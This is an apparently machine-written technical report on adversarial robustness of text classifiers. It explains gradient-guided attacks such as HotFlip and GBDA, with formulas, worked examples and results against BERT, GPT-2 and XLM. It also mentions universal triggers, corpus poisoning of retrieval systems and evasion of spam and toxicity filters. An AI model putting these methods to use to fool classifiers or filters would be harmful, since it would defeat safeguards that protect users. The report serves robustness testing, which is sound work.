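# Adversarial robustness of text classifiers to gradient-guided, meaning-preserving edits, and the case for testing it before deployment

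## What an adversarial text is and how robustness to it is scored

A text classifier is a program that sorts texts into fixed categories, such as news topics, positive and negative film reviews, or spam and legitimate email. An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed so that the classifier mislabels it, although a human would still give the original answer. *HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2017) includes an example that changes a single letter. The paper's classifier labeled a news item about the 100th birthday of South Africa's Soweto township, celebrated "in a mood of optimism", as World with 57% confidence. Changing "mood" to "mooP" made the same classifier label it Sci/Tech with 95% confidence.

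The classifier is a neural network, a long chain of arithmetic whose constants (the parameters) are set by training on labelled texts. It reads a text as a series of tokens, which are single characters for this classifier and words or pieces of words in most later models. Each token first becomes a one-hot vector, a list of zeros with a single 1 that marks the token's place in the alphabet or vocabulary. *Deep Text Classification Can be Fooled* (Liang, Li and colleagues, 2017) writes the letter "c" as (0, 0, 1, 0, ..., 0). The network converts this vector into an embedding, a list of decimal numbers that tends to be similar for words with similar uses. After further calculation, the network produces a raw score for each category, called a logit. The category with the highest logit is the classifier's answer, and a standard formula called softmax turns the logits into confidences that sum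 to 100%.

The loss is the model's error score on a text. For classifiers it is usually the negative logarithm of the confidence in the correct category, so the Soweto item's loss is about 0.56 before the edit and at least 3.0 after it, when confidence in World is at most 5%. The loss gradient describes how fast the loss changes as each part of the input changes. Training also uses gradients, but it uses those for the model's parameters, which it adjusts to lower the loss. An attacker leaves the parameters alone and looks for a change to the text that raises the loss.

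### The attacker's problem

Let x be the original text, y its correct label, J the loss, ρ some measure of distance between texts and ε the edit budget, the most that the attacker may change. The attacker looks for a text x′ that solves

$$\max_{x'} \; J(x', y) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \rho(x, x') \le \varepsilon .$$

Guo, Sablayrolles and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks against Text Transformers*, turn the problem round and minimise a quantity that shrinks as the model goes wrong. They use the margin loss,

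$$\ell(x', y) = \max\left(\phi_y - \max_{k \neq y} \phi_k + \kappa,\; 0\right),$$

where φ stands for the logits that the model gives x′ and κ is a safety margin. It reaches zero once some wrong category leads the correct one by κ. One can also fix the outcome and ask for the smallest edit that brings it about, which is how Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2016), in *Crafting Adversarial Input Sequences for Recurrent Neural Networks*, set the task up. In an untargeted attack any wrong answer will do. In a targeted attack the attacker wants a particular one.

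Researchers wrote this definition for earlier models, but *From Insight to Exploit* (2025) applies it to large language models that classify by following a written instruction, with no training on the task. The edited sentence must keep its meaning, and the model must misclassify it.

### Why text is harder than images

Most of this mathematics came from work on images, where it fits well. A pixel is a number that can change by a tiny amount, so an attacker can follow the gradient in steps too small to see, and ρ can be the largest change to any pixel. The US standards institute NIST (2025) lists this continuity as an advantage of image attacks. Text is discrete, so there is no intermediate step between "mood" and "mooP". Liang and colleagues applied the standard image method, which changes every input number slightly in the direction that raises the loss, to a description of a Suzuki motorcycle.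 The prediction changed from Means of Transportation to Company, but the text became unreadable to humans, with strings such as "aisaaadualepurposecmotorcyclecmanufac".

Choosing ρ is just as difficult. Guo and colleagues point out that inserting the word "not" is one edit but can reverse a sentence's meaning. A good paraphrase, however, may replace nearly every word and keep the meaning. Michel, Li and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluation of Adversarial Perturbations for Sequence-to-Sequence Models*, give the example of "he's very friendly" and "he's very adversarial", which differ by one word but have opposite meanings. They add that readers can generally see even one flipped character, so the idea of an invisible change does not carry over from images. Measuring distance between embeddings instead of words does not solve the problem. *Robust Context-Aware Detection of Malicious Instructions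 in Text* (2026) observes that a point close to a text's feature vector may not correspond to any text, let alone one with the same meaning.

### What the attacker can see

In a white-box attack, the attacker can read the model's parameters and so compute its gradients. In a black-box attack, the attacker sees only the model's outputs, either the confidence scores or just the winning label. An attacker who lacks the target's gradients can use a transfer attack, which means computing edits on their own model and trying them on the target. This can work because, as Papernot and colleagues note, different models often misclassify the same inputs. NIST uses "gray-box" for cases between white-box and black-box, such as an attacker who knows the architecture but not the parameters.

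Assuming white-box access overestimates what attackers know about many deployed systems. The argument for testing under it anyway comes from cryptography, where designers assume that an opponent knows everything about a system except a small, replaceable secret such as a key. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) adopt that principle in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* and add that robustness against a white-box attacker implies robustness against a black-box one, but not the reverse. Even a black-box attacker knows what task the classifier performs, and therefore roughly what data it was trained on and which kinds of change might matter, as Biggio and Roli (2018) note in *Wild Patterns*.

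### Which edits count

Because no single distance is adequate, Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) use a list of yes-or-no conditions instead in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*. An attack succeeds if the model gives the wrong answer the attacker wanted and the edited text meets every condition that applies. They sort the conditions into four kinds and illustrate each with an edit of Shakespeare's "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day?" that violates it.

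| Constraint | What it asks of the edited text | An edit that breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Semantics | The same meaning as the original | "a winter's day" |
| Grammaticality | No new grammatical errors | "Shall I compares thee" |
| Overlap | Few changes of characters | Digits and stray symbols throughout, as in "5umm3r's" |
| Non-suspicion | No sign to a reader that someone altered it | "Am I gonna compare thee" |

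Which of the four apply depends on the attacker's purpose. A student trying to get a copied essay past a plagiarism checker needs good grammar. Someone sharing pirated documents does not mind if readers notice the tampering, because the readers know about the piracy.

Edits are meant to preserve meaning so that the correct label stays the same, which is what makes the model's new answer a mistake. But an edit can preserve the meaning and still change the correct label. Morris and colleagues imagine a classifier that dates passages as Modern or Early Modern English, where changing "why" to "wherefore" keeps the meaning but changes the right answer. An edit can also change the meaning without changing the correct label. Liang and colleagues added to an encyclopedia entry on a light aircraft the invented claim that it had appeared in an American romantic film. The model's answer went from Means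 of Transportation (99.9%) to Film (90.2%), although the entry was still about an aircraft.

Borderline texts also complicate scoring. Henderson, Sinha and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Gain*, point out that a small edit to a sentence between two sentiments may legitimately change its sentiment, in which case a change in the classifier's label is not an error. They propose dividing the change in the model's output by the change in its input and comparing this ratio with the ratios for ordinary pairs of texts. This avoids a fixed edit budget, but the result depends on how one measures the change in the input.

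In this report, an edited text is valid if humans give it the same label as the original, and natural if they think it is unaltered human writing.

### The measures

The attack success rate is the share of attacked texts on which the attack makes the model err. After-attack accuracy is the share of all test texts that the model still gets right once the attacker has tried each one. Attackers normally skip texts that the model already gets wrong, and then one figure gives the other:

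$$\text{success rate} = \frac{\text{clean accuracy} - \text{after-attack accuracy}}{\text{clean accuracy}} .$$

Guo and colleagues attacked BERT, a Google language model that developers adapt to classification, on AG News, a collection of news items in four topics. Its accuracy fell from 95.1% to 2.5%. The attack's success rate, the share of originally correct answers it made wrong, was about 97.4% (92.6/95.1). Accuracy under attack and success rate can rank models differently, because accuracy under attack also depends on the model's original accuracy. A 50% success rate leaves a model that started at 95% with 47.5%, and one that started at 60% with 30%.

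Some studies report the plain drop in accuracy instead, which for BERT would be 92.6 points. *Decomposed Trust* (2025) does so for compressed language models, using AdvGLUE++, a ready-made collection of attacked texts. A fixed collection takes little computation to use and lets everyone run the same test. But it doesn't search for edits that fool the particular model being tested, so it can miss that model's weak points. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) gives the most general current definition of robustness, which is one minus the worst risk any admissible attack can cause, with risk scaled from 0 to 1.

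These figures are hard to interpret without knowing how much the attack changed the text. The simplest measure is the number of edits. Ebrahimi and colleagues allowed changes to up to 10% of a text's characters and needed 4.18% on average. To measure how much of the meaning is kept, researchers often use a sentence encoder, a model that turns a whole text into one vector. They take the cosine of the angle between the vectors of the original and the edited text, where 1 means the same direction. The BERT attack above scored 0.82. Such scores are a rough guide. Morris and colleagues cite a correlation of 0.782 between the scores of one popular encoder, the Universal Sentence Encoder, and human ratings on a standard benchmark. Henderson and colleagues report a case in which another encoder failed outright. Adding the words "fiorentino brio" to a film review that read "a benign but forgettable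 sci fi diversion" swung the classifier from 98% for one sentiment to 98% for the other, but the distance between the two texts, as measured with the encoder, was 0.0.

Perplexity is the usual automatic stand-in for fluency. A language model assigns each token a probability given the tokens before it, and perplexity is the exponential of the average negative logarithm of those probabilities. A perplexity of 20 means that the model's predictions were on average as uncertain as a choice among 20 equally likely tokens. Misspellings and odd words raise the value. More recently, researchers have used large language models to judge edited texts. *LBA* (2026), which presents an attack that needs only the classifier's winning label, used OpenAI's GPT-4o as the grader. Its results show that edits can evidently score well on meaning and badly on fluency. On AG News the attack scored 87.43% for preserving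 meaning and 15.51% for fluency, and both were the best scores among the five attacks compared.

### Why an attack gives only an upper bound

After-attack accuracy depends on the search used. A better search might break texts that survived this one, and the texts already broken would still count as failures, so the figure is an upper bound on the accuracy the model would keep against the best attack within the budget. Carlini and colleagues note that trying every permitted edit would in principle find the true worst case, but is usually intractable. For example, a 71-word review with ten permitted substitutes for each word has 11 to the power 71 variants, about 10 to the power 74. Random sampling is unlikely to find rare failures. If a system fails one time in a billion, a million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of catching a failure.

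An attack may also fail because it is weak rather than because the model is robust. Some defences distort the gradients, so a gradient-based search misses adversarial examples that still exist. *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (2022) proposes testing the attack by altering the defended model so that it certainly has adversarial examples, then running the same attack on it. If the attack finds none there either, its failure on the original model is not evidence of robustness.

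The score also depends on how one combines the results of several attacks. Evaluators commonly report only the most successful attack. Goodfellow (2018), in *New CleverHans Feature*, argues for taking the worst result for each text across all attacks, then averaging over the texts. If ten attacks each break a different tenth of the test set, the first method gives an error rate of 10%. The second gives 100%, which is the rate that an attacker who can try all ten will achieve.

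All this assumes that the edits are admissible. If an attack changes "good" to "bad" and the model's new answer is counted as an error, after-attack accuracy comes out too low and is no longer a valid bound on robustness. Human checks on the edits are therefore essential for interpreting success rates. A lower bound on robustness requires a certificate, which is a proof that no edit within a stated set changes the model's answer on a given text.

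### From spam filters to gradients

Biggio and Roli trace this field to work on spam in 2004 and complain that many authors date it to 2014, when adversarial images for deep networks became widely known. *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) described spam filtering as a game between a classifier and a spammer. Its naive Bayes filter in effect weights each word by how much more often it occurs in spam than in legitimate mail, adds up the weights and blocks the message if the total passes a threshold. The spammer knows all the weights, assigns a penalty to every change and looks for the lowest-penalty set of changes that brings the total below the threshold. Some messages are not worth altering, since an email changed beyond a certain point no longer sells anything. The penalty serves the same purpose as today's semantics constraint.

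In *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, Lowd and Meek (2005) measured how many innocent words an attacker must add to spam to get it past a filter. They trained two filters on about half a million Hotmail messages and then padded spam with different kinds of words. Random dictionary words made the mail look more like spam. Adding 150 or fewer words that are common in ordinary English but rare in spam got half of the blocked spam past either filter, without any feedback from the filter. An attacker who could send test messages needed only 30 words. In a companion paper, *Adversarial Learning* (2005), they called it unrealistic to assume that an attacker has full knowledge of the filter, and presented what is now called a black-box attack. They proved that, for a linear filter whose features are words present or absent, and with all changes counted equally, an attacker who sees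 only the filter's verdicts can find an evasion that uses at most twice the minimum number of changes, with a manageable number of queries.

These filters are linear, so the gradient is just the list of word weights. It is the same for every message, and a good word helps the attacker in any of them. In a neural network, a word's effect depends on the rest of the text, so the attacker has to compute the gradient for each text. Papernot and colleagues did this for a film-review classifier in 2016. Their procedure picked a word, computed how the output would respond to changes in its embedding, and substituted the dictionary word that came closest to changing the embedding in the damaging direction. It repeated this until the classification flipped. The procedure flipped all 2,000 reviews in the training set, changing an average of 9.18 words in reviews that averaged 71.06 words. But it did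 nothing to preserve grammar or meaning, and Papernot and colleagues left grammar to future work. For example, "I wouldn't rent this one even on dollar rental night" became "Excellent wouldn't rent this one even on dollar rental night".

A year later, Liang and colleagues paid more attention to how the edited text would read to a person, and did more of the work by hand. They used the gradient to find the phrases that mattered most to the classifier, then inserted, misspelt or removed words there. Changing "film" to "flim" in one encyclopedia entry changed the classifier's label from Film (99.6%) to Company (99.0%). They also printed the gradients for the four one-hot entries that the swap alters. Added up, these predict a rise of 0.07 in the loss for Film and a fall of about 17.5 in the loss for Company. Both directions were right, but the predicted rise for Film was far too small. Film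 was left with a probability of at most 1%, so its loss had risen to at least 4.6. A gradient gives the slope at the original text, so its estimate can be poor for a change as large as a swapped letter. At the end of 2017, HotFlip used such estimates to search automatically over every possible character swap.

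## Choosing single edits from the gradient

HotFlip needs only one gradient computation to score every possible character swap in a text. Ebrahimi and colleagues designed it for classifiers that read text character by character, but the same calculation works for words and pieces of words. *Corpus Poisoning via Approximate Greedy Gradient Descent* (Su, Nakov and Cardie, 2024) lists attacking search systems and generating adversarial prompts for chatbots among its uses beyond classification.

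### The estimate for one swap

Suppose the attacker wants to replace character a with character b at one position. In the one-hot vector for that position, the 1 has to move from a's place to b's. The change is therefore a vector v with −1 in a's place, +1 in b's place and zeros everywhere else in the text. To estimate its effect on the loss, the attacker multiplies v by the gradient, and only two entries of the gradient survive:

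$$J(x+v) - J(x) \;\approx\; \nabla_x J^{\top} v \;=\; \frac{\partial J}{\partial x^{(b)}} - \frac{\partial J}{\partial x^{(a)}} .$$

The gradient has an entry for every character of the alphabet at every position in the text, including characters that are not currently there. One forward pass (running the text through the network to get the loss) and one backward pass (working back through the same arithmetic to get the gradient) therefore give an estimate of how much each possible swap would change the loss. The attacker picks the swap with the largest estimated increase.

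The same estimate can be written in terms of embeddings. A model stores its embeddings as the rows of a table, and multiplying a one-hot vector by the table picks out one row. The gradient entry for a symbol is therefore the dot product of its embedding e with the gradient taken at the embedding, and the estimate becomes

$$(e_b - e_a)^{\top} \nabla_e J ,$$

the difference between the two word vectors multiplied by the gradient. Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, used this form to find short strings of tokens that cause the same error in front of almost any text. Scoring a whole vocabulary at one position takes one dot product per word, which was cheaper than a single forward pass for every model they attacked. Researchers still use the formula unchanged. *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through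 Trace Rewriting* (2026) applies it to a model's written reasoning, to make that reasoning less useful for training a copy of the model.

As a toy example, suppose a classifier correctly labels "a good film" as positive, and there are three possible replacements for "good". Each embedding has two numbers, and the gradient at the position of "good" is (1, −0.5).

| Word | Embedding | Gradient entry | Estimated change in loss |
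|---|---|---|---|
| good (current) | (0.4, 0.4) | 0.2 | |
| bad | (0.9, 0.0) | 0.9 | +0.7 |
| decent | (0.6, 0.2) | 0.5 | +0.3 |
| great | (0.1, 0.4) | −0.1 | −0.3 |

"Bad" has the highest estimate, but it reverses the meaning, so the semantics constraint rules it out. The attacker tries "decent" next. If the loss on the original text is 0.4 (67% confidence in "positive"), the estimated new loss is 0.7, or just under 50% confidence, which would change a two-way classifier's answer. The attacker then checks with a forward pass. If the true loss is 0.62, the classifier is still 54% confident in the right answer, so this edit alone has failed. The attacker can either keep it and add a second edit or try another word.

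### Insertions, deletions and several edits

An inserted character pushes the rest of the word one place right, so HotFlip treats an insertion as a chain of flips. Turning "past" into "pas!t" changes the fourth character from "t" to "!" and the fifth from padding (a filler symbol that makes all words the same length) to "t". The estimate is the sum of the two differences. A deletion shifts the later characters left. To turn "actor" into "actr", "o" changes to "r" and the old "r" changes to padding. A long chain has more terms than a single flip, so Ebrahimi and colleagues divide the sum by the length of the change vector, which is √(2N) for N flips. This correction may not matter much, since a follow-up on machine translation, *On Adversarial Examples for Character-Level Neural Machine Translation* (Ebrahimi, Lowd and Dou, 2018), found that it had little impact.

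One edit is often not enough, and there are several ways to choose more. The fastest is a one-shot attack, which computes the gradient once and applies the best edit to every word at the same time. Greedy search makes the single best edit, recomputes the gradient on the edited text and repeats. Beam search does this for several partly edited texts in parallel. At each step it extends all of them and keeps only the best few, so a sequence of edits can survive even if its first edit was not the top choice. HotFlip scores a sequence by adding up the estimates along the way:

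$$\nabla J(x_0)^{\top} v_1 \;+\; \nabla J(x_1)^{\top} v_2 \;+\; \nabla J(x_2)^{\top} v_3 .$$

This is the sum for three edits with change vectors v₁, v₂ and v₃, where x₀ is the original text and x₁ and x₂ are the versions after one and two edits. The translation follow-up got better results by adding only the estimate for the next edit to the true loss of the current text, which the forward pass has already computed. This keeps the errors in earlier estimates from accumulating.

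Let r be the number of edits allowed, b the beam width (how many partly edited texts the search keeps), L the number of characters in the text and |V| the size of the alphabet. HotFlip needs on the order of br forward passes and as many backward passes, because it computes a new gradient for each of the b texts at each of the r steps. Without gradients, the attacker would have to run the classifier on all L|V| possible flips of each text at each step, which takes on the order of brL|V| forward passes. For a text of 200 characters, an alphabet of 70 symbols, 20 edits and a beam width of 10, HotFlip needs about 200 forward and 200 backward passes, while the search without gradients needs about 2.8 million forward passes. A brute-force search over every set of 20 flips, which Ebrahimi and colleagues use as a comparison on their conference poster, would need about 10^64 forward passes.

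A wider beam takes more computation. In *White-to-Black*, Gil, Chai and colleagues (2019) measured how much it helps an attacker by counting the character flips needed to change the answer of a toxic-comment classifier trained on Wikipedia discussions. About 15% of the comments consisted mostly of repeated profanities, which take many flips to disguise, so the paper also gives averages without those comments. The times below follow from the relative speeds it reports.

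| Search | Flips, all comments | Flips, without repeated profanities | Seconds per comment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random flips | 56.0 | 24.57 | |
| Greedy | 13.8 | 2.24 | 1.0 |
| Beam width 5 | 4.6 | 2.18 | 1.2 |
| Beam width 10 | 4.5 | 2.16 | 2.3 |
| Gradient shortlist, then exact checks | 3.2 | 1.66 | 6.5 |

Greedy search was nearly as good as beam search on ordinary comments, but beam search was clearly better on hard ones. A beam width of 5 took barely longer per comment than greedy search because it needed a third as many flips. Doubling the width to 10 doubled the time for almost no gain. Wallace and colleagues also found that beam search improved attacks on classifiers only a little, though it greatly improved attacks on systems that answer questions about a passage.

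### When the estimate misleads

HotFlip's formula is the start of a Taylor expansion, which describes a function near a point by its slope, then its curvature, and so on:

$$J(x+v) = J(x) + \nabla J^{\top} v + \tfrac{1}{2} v^{\top} H v + \dots$$

Here H is the matrix of second derivatives, which measures how the loss curves. HotFlip uses only the slope. *GlitchMiner* (2024), which uses gradient search to find tokens that language models mishandle, points out that this kind of approximation is most accurate near the starting point. Swaps rarely stay near it, and the loss can curve a lot over that distance, as it did with the misspelling "flim".

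Edits also interact. If the attacker makes two changes, v₁ and v₂, the expansion contains a term, v₁ᵀHv₂, that is missing from the estimates for each change alone. For example, suppose a review calls a film "very good". Changing "very" to "not" makes it negative, and so does changing "good" to "bad", but making both changes gives "not bad", which is mild praise. A one-shot attack could easily make both. Greedy and beam search are less prone to this mistake because they recompute the gradient after each edit.

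If a model reads pieces of words, the tokenizer may split the text differently after a swap, so the model reads different tokens from the ones the attacker scored. Wallace and colleagues split the text again after every swap and found that this rarely affected the search, but their strings were only three to six tokens long.

Ebrahimi, Lowd and Dou compared the estimated and true increases in loss after changing one character in every word of German test sentences. The rank correlation was 0.61, and the estimates varied less than the true values. They concluded that the estimate is good enough for ranking edits. However, they compared whole sentences, and longer sentences have more terms in both the estimated and true totals, which could account for part of the correlation. An attacker needs to rank candidate edits within one text, and Su and colleagues measured something closer to that on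 search systems. The best token ranked first by gradient 9% of the time and in the top ten 58% of the time. Ten random guesses from the vocabulary of 32,500 tokens would include it about 0.03% of the time.

*ADAPT* (Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins, 2026) reports a similar pattern in Gemma 2 2B, a small Google language model, from a search for text that strongly activates chosen internal features. Among the 1,024 tokens the gradient ranked highest, the swaps that helped were spread almost evenly over the ranks, but the biggest improvements were concentrated near the top. The gradient also ranked many good swaps low.

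The usual remedy is to use the gradient only to shortlist replacement tokens, then choose among them by running the model on each candidate. Chan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Perturbations Propagate*, replaced up to 30% of the tokens in passages given to GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, and measured its average loss in predicting the text, which was 3.92 before any edits. Trying only the top-ranked token at each position raised the loss to 8.91, while checking the top 100 raised it to 11.65. Random tokens raised it to about 8.5, so the gradient's first choice alone was hardly better than chance, although that version of the attack may have made fewer edits because it skipped any swap that did not raise the loss. With a shortlist of 50, the attack beat random swaps at the same positions in all six models they tried. Wallace and colleagues likewise report that checking several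 candidates "greatly improves results", and Li, Eustratiadis and Kanoulas (2025), in *Reproducing HotFlip for Corpus Poisoning Attacks in Dense Retrieval*, check 100 at each step.

None of these recent measurements comes from a text classifier, and the errors seem to matter less for character edits. According to the HotFlip poster, the gradient-based search needed on average one more flip than exact scoring to fool the news classifier. Exact checks similarly reduced the average in the toxicity results, from 4.5 flips to 3.2. Each position has only dozens of alternative characters, so there are probably fewer good ones for a noisy ranking to miss.

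In a robustness test, these errors all make the model look more robust than it is. *ADAPT* found that repeated runs from the same starting text often got stuck at different end points, so one failed run is weak evidence of robustness. Someone can also deliberately alter a model to make its gradient misleading, and *Gradient-based Analysis of NLP Models is Manipulable* (2020) describes sentiment classifiers altered in this way. HotFlip changed the original model's answer with a single swap on 31.7% of the texts, but needed two swaps to reach a similar share on one altered version. On another, HotFlip swapped stop-words (very common words such as "the" and "of") first, instead of the words that mattered.

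### Character edits and word edits in the first experiments

Ebrahimi and colleagues tested HotFlip on AG News, which has 120,000 training items and 7,600 test items. Their target was a CharCNN-LSTM. In this model, a convolutional network slides over the characters of each word, six at a time, and builds a vector for the word. A recurrent network then reads these vectors in order. The attacker could change up to 10% of the characters and searched with a beam width of 10. To protect the meaning, the researchers allowed an edit only if the resulting string was not a word in the vocabulary, so "mood" could become "mooP" but not "moon".

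HotFlip attacked a tenth of the test set and varied how confident the classifier had to be in its wrong answer for an attack to count as a success. Even when the required confidence was 0.9, the attack fooled the classifier on more than 90% of the texts. At the easier threshold of 0.5, it changed an average of 4.18% of characters. Greedy search did worse, especially at high confidence, as did an attacker who tried random character changes without using the gradient. About 80% of the edits were flips, and deletions outnumbered insertions by two to one. In a separate run on the full test set, with flips only and any wrong answer counted, the success rate was 98.16%. Human readers gave the edited texts nearly the same labels as the originals.

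The word-level experiment used a different task and a simpler model, a convolutional network that judges film reviews from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank as positive or negative. Swapping whole words can easily change what a text says, so the rules were much stricter:

- The embeddings of the old and new words had to have a cosine similarity above 0.8.
- Both words had to be the same part of speech.
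- The attacker could not replace stop-words, or swap a word for another form of itself.

With these rules, HotFlip produced only 41 adversarial examples, each with one or two swaps, from 2% of the reviews that the model had classified correctly. In one, changing "good" to "terrific" made the classifier err on a review that called "Enigma" a good name for a film "this deliberately obtuse and unapproachable". Ebrahimi and colleagues concluded that such examples pose less of a threat to word-level models. The survey *Towards a Robust Deep Neural Network in Texts* (2019) went further, calling HotFlip unsuitable for large-scale experiments.

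Part of the gap comes from how the two models represent words. A word-level model has a fixed list of words and gives every string outside it the same "unknown" vector. A character-level model builds a vector for any string, and the vector for a misspelling can be close to that of an unrelated word. A reader can still recognize "loral" as "local" and "pas!t" as "past", but for the CharCNN-LSTM, the closest words to "loral" included "moral" and "coral", and the closest to "pas!t" were "pasturing", "pasture" and "pastor".

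The rules explain much of the rest. The gradient tends to rank highest the words typical of the wrong category, and in sentiment analysis those are often words that reverse the meaning. The similarity rule also limits how much damage a swap can do. Two word vectors of equal length with a cosine of 0.8 are 0.63 times that length apart, compared with 1.41 times for unrelated words. The estimate is the gradient multiplied by the difference between the two vectors, so if the classifier uses the same embeddings that the rule compares, the largest possible estimate falls by more than half. The 2% therefore reflects how few damaging swaps the rules left, and is weak evidence of how the model would handle word swaps in general.

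Later results with looser rules support this reading. In *Single Word Change is All You Need*, Xu, Alnegheimish and colleagues (2024) changed exactly one word per text and succeeded against BERT-based classifiers on 82.7% of AG News items and 93.5% of film reviews. They masked each word in turn, used the gradient at the mask to estimate the effect of every word in the vocabulary, and tested the most promising swaps on the classifier. They then listed the 50 words that most often changed its output and tried them at every position in each new text. Swapping in "online", for instance, repeatedly changed the predicted label from business news to technology news. Where several edits worked, the attack chose the one that scored best on similarity and fluency, but it set no minimum for either. HotFlip was tested on a different model, so the looser rules may not explain the whole difference. Even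 so, single-word swaps were a much bigger weakness than the 41 examples had suggested.

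## Optimising the whole text by gradient descent

HotFlip's estimates can be inaccurate when edits interact or when a swap is large. Later attacks adjust every position together. They represent the edits as continuous values, update those values over many gradient steps, and convert them back into tokens at the end.

### GBDA and its table of token probabilities

In 2021 Guo and colleagues published GBDA (Gradient-based Distributional Attack), which targets transformers, the type of network behind BERT, GPT-2 and most language models since. GBDA looks for a probability distribution over texts instead of a single adversarial text. For a text of n tokens and a vocabulary of V tokens, it keeps a table Θ with n rows and V columns. Softmax turns row i into a list of probabilities, πᵢ, for the token at position i, and drawing one token from each row gives a complete text z. The attacker adjusts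 Θ so that the drawn texts have as low a margin loss ℓ as possible on average:

$$\min_{\Theta} \; \mathbb{E}_{z \sim P_\Theta} \, \ell(z, y; h) .$$

Here y is the correct label, h is the classifier and 𝔼 is the average over draws.

Gradient descent cannot solve this directly. A small change in Θ alters the odds of drawing "good" or "decent", but each draw is still one word or the other, so the loss on a drawn text does not vary smoothly with Θ. GBDA gets round this in two steps. The first is to let the classifier read mixtures of tokens. A transformer looks up an embedding e(j) for each token j, and GBDA feeds it a weighted average of embeddings instead:

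$$e(\pi_i) = \sum_{j=1}^{V} (\pi_i)_j \, e(j) .$$

In the toy example from the previous section, "good" had the embedding (0.4, 0.4) and "decent" had (0.6, 0.2). A position that is 70% "good" and 30% "decent" has the embedding (0.46, 0.34). The classifier can process this like any other embedding, and the loss now changes smoothly as the percentages change.

Mixtures create a problem of their own, because a blend of several words might fool the classifier when none of the words would do so alone. The second step therefore keeps the mixtures close to real tokens. GBDA draws them from a distribution called the Gumbel-softmax:

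$$(\tilde{\pi}_i)_j = \frac{\exp\big((\Theta_{i,j} + g_{i,j})/T\big)}{\sum_{v=1}^{V} \exp\big((\Theta_{i,v} + g_{i,v})/T\big)} .$$

The g terms are random numbers drawn from the Gumbel distribution, which is bell-shaped but lopsided. If the attacker added them to the row and picked the token with the highest total, each token's chance of being picked would equal its softmax probability. The formula replaces that hard choice with a soft mixture of tokens, and the temperature T controls how soft it is. If only two tokens are in contention and their totals differ by 1, the mixture at T = 1 is 73% the higher-scoring token and 27% the other. At T = 0.1, it is more than 99.99% the higher-scoring token. A low temperature therefore gives nearly real tokens while leaving a gradient to follow.

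### Keeping the text fluent and similar

With the margin loss alone, any string that fools the classifier would be acceptable, so GBDA adds two penalties, which the attacker can differentiate in the same way.

The fluency penalty comes from a causal language model g, which predicts each token from those before it. It is the negative log-likelihood (NLL), the quantity that perplexity averages and exponentiates, extended to mixtures:

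$$\mathrm{NLL}_g(\pi) = -\sum_{i=1}^{n} \sum_{j=1}^{V} (\pi_i)_j \, \log p_g\big(j \mid e(\pi_1) \cdots e(\pi_{i-1})\big) .$$

Each token adds its usual penalty, weighted by its share of the mixture. The total penalty grows when the attack puts weight on tokens to which the language model assigns low probability at that point.

The similarity penalty uses BERTScore, a measure of how well one text covers the content of another. A language model gives each token a contextual embedding, a vector that depends on the surrounding sentence as well as the word. If the original text has vectors vᵢ and the edited one has vectors v′ⱼ, the score is

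$$R(x, x') = \sum_{i} w_i \, \max_j \, v_i^{\top} v'_j .$$

For every original token, the formula finds the closest match anywhere in the edited text, then averages these matches. The weights wᵢ are larger for rare words, so losing "Soweto" costs more than losing "the". The penalty ρ is 1 − R. The full objective is then

$$\mathcal{L}(\Theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\tilde{\pi}} \Big[ \ell(e(\tilde{\pi}), y; h) + \lambda_{\mathrm{lm}} \, \mathrm{NLL}_g(\tilde{\pi}) + \lambda_{\mathrm{sim}} \, \rho(x, \tilde{\pi}) \Big] .$$

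The two λs control how heavily the objective penalises awkward wording and lost meaning. Once the classifier is wrong by the safety margin κ, the first term is zero, and further steps make the text more fluent and closer to the original. There is no hard limit on the number of edits, and setting the λs lower makes the attack more aggressive.

Guo and colleagues start with a table of zeros, then set the original token's value in each row to 12 or 15. With BERT's vocabulary of about 30,500 tokens, this gives the original token about 84% or 99% of the probability, respectively. The attack then takes 100 steps with Adam, a common form of gradient descent, and averages over ten random mixtures at each step. All edits pass through the classifier together, so each gradient reflects how they interact.

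Guo and colleagues illustrated the fluency term by running the attack on GPT-2 with and without it. One news item reported that the European Commission was about to approve accession talks with Turkey, and the classifier labelled it World with 99% confidence. With the fluency term, the attack changed "European Commission" to "eurozone Union" and Turkey to Barcelona, and the classifier labelled the result Business with 100% confidence. Without the term, the text contained strings such as "Thecom Commission" and "accessrage negotiations". The version with the fluency term reads much better, but it reports different news from the original.

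### From probabilities back to words

After the last step, the attacker draws ordinary texts from the table and runs each one through the classifier. Some of these texts don't fool it, because the optimisation worked on mixtures. Guo and colleagues draw up to 100 texts and stop at the first one the classifier gets wrong, so the attack succeeds much more often than a single draw would. If each draw has a 5% chance of fooling the classifier, at least one of 100 will do so 99.4% of the time. Repeated attempts are fair in a white-box test because an attacker who has the model can try as many texts as they like.

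Writing the drawn tokens out as text and tokenizing that text again can produce different tokens. For example, "jui" and "cy" spell "juicy", which BERT's tokenizer may split into "juic" and "y". About 2% of tokens changed this way, and the published accuracies reflect these changes because the researchers retokenized every text before scoring it.

They attacked 1,000 randomly chosen test texts from each dataset. Besides AG News, the datasets were DBPedia (encyclopedia entries sorted by subject), Yelp (reviews of businesses) and IMDB (film reviews). The targets were BERT, GPT-2 and XLM, a model trained on both English and German. The table gives accuracy before and after the attack.

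| Dataset | GPT-2 | XLM | BERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 94.8% → 6.6% | 94.4% → 5.4% | 95.1% → 2.5% |
| DBPedia | 99.2% → 5.2% | 99.1% → 7.6% | 99.2% → 7.1% |
| Yelp | 97.8% → 2.9% | 96.3% → 3.4% | 97.3% → 4.7% |
| IMDB | 93.8% → 7.6% | 87.6% → 0.1% | 93.0% → 3.0% |

The average cosine similarity between original and edited texts, measured with the Universal Sentence Encoder, ranged from 0.80 for DBPedia to 0.98 for IMDB. The IMDB reviews probably scored higher because they are longer, so a few changed words make up a smaller share of the text.

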